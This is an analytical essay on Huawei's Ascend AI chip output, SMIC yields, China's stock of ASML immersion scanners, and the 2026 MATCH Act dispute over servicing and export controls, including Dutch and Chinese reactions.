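If a fab gets a yield of 80 percent on a 100 mm² phone die, its process has 0.22 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, the yield on a 665 mm² die, the size usually reported for the Ascend 910B, would be 23 percent.

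Published estimates are similar. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest Ascend chips had risen to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier. For SMIC's 5 nm process, the American Enterprise Institute cites yields as low as 20 percent and costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's. If those costs are per wafer and TSMC's yield is, say, 60 percent, each working die from SMIC would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC at the 20 percent yield.

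Huawei has potential chip suppliers besides SMIC. The House committee describes a network of fabs with close ties to Huawei, including Pengxinwei (PXW), Pengxinxu (PST), SwaySure and SiEn. PXW specialises in advanced logic chips. A subsidiary of Shenzhen's state asset agency owns PXW, PST and SwaySure. The United States blacklisted PXW in December 2022 but did not blacklist the other three until December 2024. By then all three were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers. US listings did not generally bind ASML, which in 2024 sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list.

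### Estimates of Ascend output

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four:

| Source of estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | At most 200,000 processors made in China | – |
| Press reports cited by the House committee | Equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910C | – |
| Analysis cited by the House committee | 800,000 Ascend 910C | About 300,000, if memory stays scarce |
| American Enterprise Institute | 800,000 Ascend processors shipped | Enough capacity for 1.6 million dies, Huawei's target |

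Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The American government's figure covers only chips made in China, but Huawei also used dies from TSMC. TechInsights found one in an Ascend 910B in 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the 800,000 processors shipped in 2025 used TSMC dies that Huawei had stockpiled. Domestic output of 200,000 and total shipments of 800,000 could therefore both be correct.

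The figures for 2026 are also in different units. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 Ascend 910Cs. The forecast of 300,000 already accounts for a memory shortage.

### From scanner hours to processors

The following calculation estimates how many Ascend 910C processors one immersion scanner could support in a year:

wafers = wafers per hour × hours in use ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

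processors = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

The American Enterprise Institute puts the speed of the current NXT:1980 series at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. It estimates that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each. A deliberately pessimistic count treats all 80 steps as immersion exposures and quadruples 12 of them, for a total of 68 + 48 = 116 exposures. The other inputs are an assumed 6,000 hours of use a year (about 70 percent of the time), the 20 percent yield mentioned above, and 80 dies per wafer, the number of 665 mm² dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer.

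275 × 6,000 ÷ 116 = 14,200 wafers

14,200 × 80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 = 114,000 processors

At this rate seven scanners could print Huawei's target of 1.6 million working dies. That is 2 percent of the fleet CTS counted. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Processors per scanner per year |
|---|---|
| None | 114,000 |
| 330 wafers an hour instead of 275 | 137,000 |
| 8,760 hours instead of 6,000 | 166,000 |
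| 40 percent yield instead of 20 | 228,000 |
| One die per processor (Ascend 910B) | 228,000 |
| 34 exposures instead of 116 | 388,000 |

The number of exposures matters most. The lower figure is the Tom's Hardware estimate for the 7 nm node, and the true number is probably closer to it than to 116, because a fab can print the coarser layers with dry scanners. Scanners run below their rated speed and lose time to mask changes and test wafers, but 28 would be enough even if these losses cut output by three quarters. CTS counts 28 NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i machines in China, although some may be in fabs that couldn't make Ascend chips.

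The American Enterprise Institute reaches a similar conclusion on the more generous assumption that scanners run all year. It estimates that the 90 or so bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. With 116 exposures per wafer, its own inputs give 1.9 million, but either number is far more than Huawei needs.

### What held output back

China made only about 200,000 Ascend processors in 2025. Yield is a better possible explanation than the number of scanners, which cannot account for so low a total. A fab that processes 100,000 wafers a year gets enough working dies for 800,000 Ascend 910Cs at a yield of 20 percent and for 1.6 million at 40 percent, using the same scanners.

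Yield is low partly because SMIC lacks EUV scanners and must rely on multiple patterning. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. But the Dutch government had blocked EUV since 2019, so this handicap predates the 2023 rules. The 2023 Dutch rules could lower yield further by keeping out scanners with better overlay, and Japan's could do so by keeping out etching and deposition tools. SMIC does not publish the yield data needed to separate these effects.

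A shortage of other equipment would also explain why so many scanners produce so few advanced chips. The House committee found that SMIC's capacity for advanced logic had grown little since the United States blacklisted the company in 2020 and restricted tools for all of China in 2022. SMIC needs American and Japanese machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and more scanners cannot replace them. This explanation supports the view that tool controls matter, but it would mean that much of their effect came from American rules.

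If most Ascend processors shipped in 2025 contained TSMC's dies, high shipments that year did not prove that SMIC had overcome the controls. As Huawei uses up its stock of TSMC dies, its output will depend more on SMIC, which makes 2026 a better test of Chinese production than any earlier year.

Memory may be the tightest limit on Ascend output in 2026. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. CXMT plans to make it in volume, but some assessments cited by the House committee identify Chinese HBM output as a key limit on AI chips. If SMIC made 1.6 million dies and Huawei had memory for only 300,000 two-die processors, a million dies would be left over. Further limits on SMIC's scanners would then reduce Ascend output only if they cut die production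 by more than 60 percent. Tool controls could still limit Ascend output by limiting CXMT's HBM production, because CXMT buys from four of the five toolmakers.

### Too late, too narrow, or costly enough

Critics of the 2023 rules have strong evidence that they took effect too slowly. ASML could ship its best immersion scanners to China until the end of 2023, eleven months after the governments agreed on controls in principle. It could ship the NXT:1980i without a Dutch licence for another eight months. The American Enterprise Institute argues that this gap let Chinese firms stock up, and the calculation above suggests they needed only a few dozen machines.

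When the three countries agreed on their limits, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, argued that denying China 14, 7 or 5 nm technology would require banning every tool able to print the features those nodes need. The overlay limit in the Dutch order left out a scanner that could do 7 nm work. The think tank CNAS (2025) calls the resulting access to older immersion tools a loophole that Chinese chipmakers are quietly exploiting. The 2025 purchases also pose a problem for defenders of the later, wider rules. CTS estimates that China received as many NXT:1980i scanners that year, under a licence requirement, as it had in 2024.

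The argument for the controls is that they made 7 nm production expensive and kept it from advancing, though they were never likely to stop it. SMIC took more than two years to go from N+2 to N+3, and N+3 is still not equivalent to TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. The House committee wants much stricter controls, but it credits the existing American, Dutch and Japanese rules with helping to keep China's share of advanced logic capacity small. The committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, many of them Nvidia products with two to four times the performance of an Ascend 910C.

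@lithos_graphein goes further, arguing that China's current chips will become obsolete while it remains dependent on older Western scanners, so Washington has no reason to hurry. The argument is persuasive about the quality of a single chip but weaker on quantity, because Huawei can partly make up for slower processors by using more of them, and China already has enough immersion scanners to print the dies.

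## The dispute over servicing and further sales, 2024 to 2026

Chinese fabs already own several hundred immersion scanners, far more than Huawei needs for its Ascend chips, so a ban on new sales alone would barely affect Ascend production for years. American politicians who want tighter controls have therefore focused on the machines already in China, which still depend on ASML's engineers and parts. In 2026 Congress took up the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict servicing as well as sales.

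### What a scanner needs to keep running

Scanners need constant servicing, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at fabs to maintain and calibrate their machines and replace worn parts. Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, and Gigaphoton, in Japan, supply one of these parts, the excimer laser that produces a DUV scanner's light. Immersion scanners also need specialised maintenance about every six months, and the American Enterprise Institute notes that ASML often carries it out on site. Some servicing can be done remotely, such as diagnosis, software updates and advice on adjusting the process.

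Experts disagree about how long the scanners would last without this help. ChinaTalk reports that some expect all of them to be unusable within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, thinks an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop operating. None of these forecasts is based on published measurements of how fast an unserviced scanner loses speed or accuracy.

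Loss of accuracy would probably become a problem before a shortage of working scanners did. A scanner that drifts out of calibration can still expose wafers, but its overlay gets worse, which lowers yield in multiple patterning. A fab could use such a scanner for older kinds of chips and keep its best machines for the dense layers. It could also strip broken scanners for parts.

China has many more scanners than Huawei's suppliers need for Ascend chips. By the calculation in the previous section, 28 scanners could print the dies Huawei wants in 2026, even if they lost much of their machine time. If half of China's 343 scanners failed every year, 43 would still work after three years and 21 after four. This optimistically assumes that fabs could move the surviving machines to Ascend production and keep them accurate. But it suggests that a servicing ban would take years to create a shortage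 of scanners, although it could reduce yield much sooner.

### Who can service the machines now

The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk, including tools they could no longer sell to those fabs. In April, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) confirmed that the Dutch government still allowed servicing and repair in China.

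The Dutch government could still make servicing much harder without a new law, by refusing the licences ASML needs to supply parts, software and upgrades for controlled scanners. Japan's rules give its government similar power over Tokyo Electron and Nikon.

American rules already cover some of ASML's work besides that done by its American employees. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted licences for software that could adapt DUV scanners for multiple patterning, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own ways to make 7 nm chips on older ASML machines.

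If ASML left China, Chinese fabs could still find engineers to repair its machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China directly, and toolmakers often use local subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects these engineers to stay and keep repairing the machines for higher pay. But some specialised jobs still require engineers from the Netherlands.

Parts would be harder to replace, though unauthorised suppliers are common in the chip industry and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to provide light sources. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs had used independent engineers and parts from secondary channels to upgrade older ASML scanners. This is evidence that fabs can get both parts and skilled labour without ASML, but weaker evidence that they could maintain hundreds of scanners this way, because ASML was still servicing machines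 in China at the time.

### What the MATCH Act would require

U.S. Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* on 13 April 2026, eleven days after the House version. The Senate bill gives the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the tools and fabs it covers.

The list of tools must include all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their overlay, as well as cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools and equipment for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The departments must add other tools that China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make well enough or in sufficient volume. A country of concern makes enough of a tool only if its output could meet 75 percent of these countries' current demand.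 The tool is good enough only if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's version.

The bill covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips. It also covers every site of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, along with their affiliates and joint-venture partners. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying tools for older fabs and later moving the tools to advanced ones. The bill would also cut off Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment from foreign components.

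The bill calls for a licence requirement for exporting the listed tools to anywhere in China or servicing them there, with a policy of refusing the licences. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China are exempt.

American diplomats would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent rules. For each allied country that makes such tools, the two departments would then have to certify to Congress either that the country has adopted equivalent rules or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security. They could postpone this once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps.

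If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's tools, either directly or by restricting essential components. It would also have to require American licences for servicing at the covered fabs and refuse those licences.

The bill would extend US authority to any foreign product that has any American content or contains chips presumably made with American technology or equipment. Practically every modern scanner would qualify, including the EUV machine that fell below the 25 percent threshold in 2019.

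An ally could end the American controls by adopting equivalent controls. The 2023 American rule on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i worked the same way, and the Dutch government responded by controlling both models itself.

### From bill to defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in the spring. In June Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed adding a milder text to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the Senate bill mainly in these respects:

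| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Exports of listed tools to China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing in covered fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no denial policy stated |
| Companies covered at all sites | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already restricted, Chinese toolmakers |
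| Expiry | None | After five years |

The amendment is ambiguous about servicing. One clause requires officials to certify that they review export licences with a presumption of denial, and the next requires them to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard". This could mean that the presumption of denial also applies to servicing, or only that the United States and its allies should apply a common standard.

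Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a bill attached to it is much more likely to pass. By mid-July lawmakers were moving to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the NDAA (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two versions.

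According to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026), the MATCH Act looked unlikely to become law until November. Then new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China strengthened the supporters of tighter controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over the Senate bill, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico).

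A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's had been the last approval needed to attach the three bills. He added that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. Allies would have 150 days to align. Faisal writes for Paktechstan, a small technology site, and as of 4 December Congress had not released the negotiated text that would confirm his account. His account is plausible because the June amendment had already dropped the explicit policy of denying servicing licences. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill.

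The change would matter because a licence requirement with a policy of denial is close to a ban, while a plain licence requirement leaves the decision to the administration. Reiners points out that President Trump has tried to protect Nvidia and stay on good terms with Xi Jinping, so his officials might approve much of the servicing. But a later administration could refuse the same licences without asking Congress, so ASML's business in China would depend on American politics even if nothing changed at first.

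### Allies, companies and Beijing

The bill's sponsors argue that American companies should not be the only ones to give up this business. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the controls should apply uniformly to American and allied firms. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. ChinaTalk says servicing in China provides up to 25 percent of an allied company's income. That figure is too high for ASML, which expects only about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, including sales of new machines.

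Some American politicians also want to stop new sales immediately. In April John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, warned Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to begin shipping some of its DUV machines to China as early as autumn. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) describes his letter, in which he urged the administration to curb the sales.

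The Dutch government objects mainly to American law applying outside the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dutch diplomats and members of the royal family have lobbied against the MATCH Act. In late November, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

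Allies have refused to comply before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk recounts the episode but argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of negotiation and threatens particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply. It also argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments have implicitly accepted some American jurisdiction over chip tools, for example to prevent smuggling through other countries. This last argument is a weak answer to the Dutch objection, because a government can welcome help in enforcing its own rules and still refuse stricter American ones.

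Dutch opposition also has an economic motive. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The bill could also expose the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation. Reiners points out that European companies also suffered when Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures. He expects China would readily make an example of the Netherlands to deter other countries from siding with Washington.

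Chow reported that Beijing denounced the chip measures in July as a threat to global supply chains. ChinaTalk suggests that retaliation might be milder if Congress imposed the controls, because Trump could tell Xi that the decision was not his. But it concedes that China might not care which branch of government was responsible. The American Enterprise Institute also considers retaliation likely but still favours a servicing ban.

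Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) names the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron alongside ASML as a target of the bill. ChinaTalk writes that Chinese versions of Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and hard to produce in large numbers. If a Chinese fab lost access to Tokyo Electron's engineers, it could eventually replace the company's machines with Chinese ones, and Tokyo Electron might never win the customer back.

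### Would tighter controls speed up Chinese scanners?

ASML makes the same argument about lithography. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only lead Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A fab that can buy an NXT:1980i has little reason to accept a worse Chinese scanner, and without customers a Chinese toolmaker will struggle to find and fix its machine's faults.

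China has been developing its own scanners, even in 2024 and 2025, when its fabs were buying about 90 NXT:1980i machines a year. In April 2026 the Chinese toolmaker SMEE was advertising an immersion scanner as capable of 10 nm chips and already in mass production, according to a Korean report that van Gerven cites, which gave no specifications. In late July Reuters reported that China had started producing immersion scanners, with about five expected in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

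These machines do not yet appear ready for volume production. Chiu (2026) made that assessment in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* at the end of October, when China's leading chipmakers were still waiting for a domestic scanner that might arrive later in the year. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm ones. A successful test would show that the scanner can print the patterns, but a fab also needs to know how many wafers it exposes per hour, how well it maintains overlay and how often it breaks down. Outsiders cannot compare it with an NXT:1980i without those figures.

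Twenty scanners in 2027 would replace less than a quarter of the NXT:1980i machines that China is estimated to have bought in 2025. Meeting the Senate bill's threshold of 75 percent of demand would take about 67 a year. But China would have about 25 domestic scanners by the end of 2027, close to the 28 that would be enough for Huawei's 2026 Ascend target if they performed like ASML's. Even a small Chinese scanner industry could therefore matter for AI chips long before it could meet the whole country's demand.

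Chiu contends, contrary to ASML, that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's progress on scanners. Both effects are possible, since servicing keeps Chinese fabs productive and their engineers experienced, while a ban would give those fabs a stronger reason to buy Chinese tools. The MATCH Act would try to limit the second effect by cutting off Chinese toolmakers' foreign components. Dassen's warning is more convincing for etching and deposition, where Chinese substitutes already exist, than for lithography, where a ban could hurt the fabs for years before domestic scanners made up the loss.

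Chinese EUV machines are further away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

A Chinese scanner of either type would also need photoresist. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical make most of the world's advanced resist. It lasts only months, so Chinese fabs cannot stockpile it as they did scanners.
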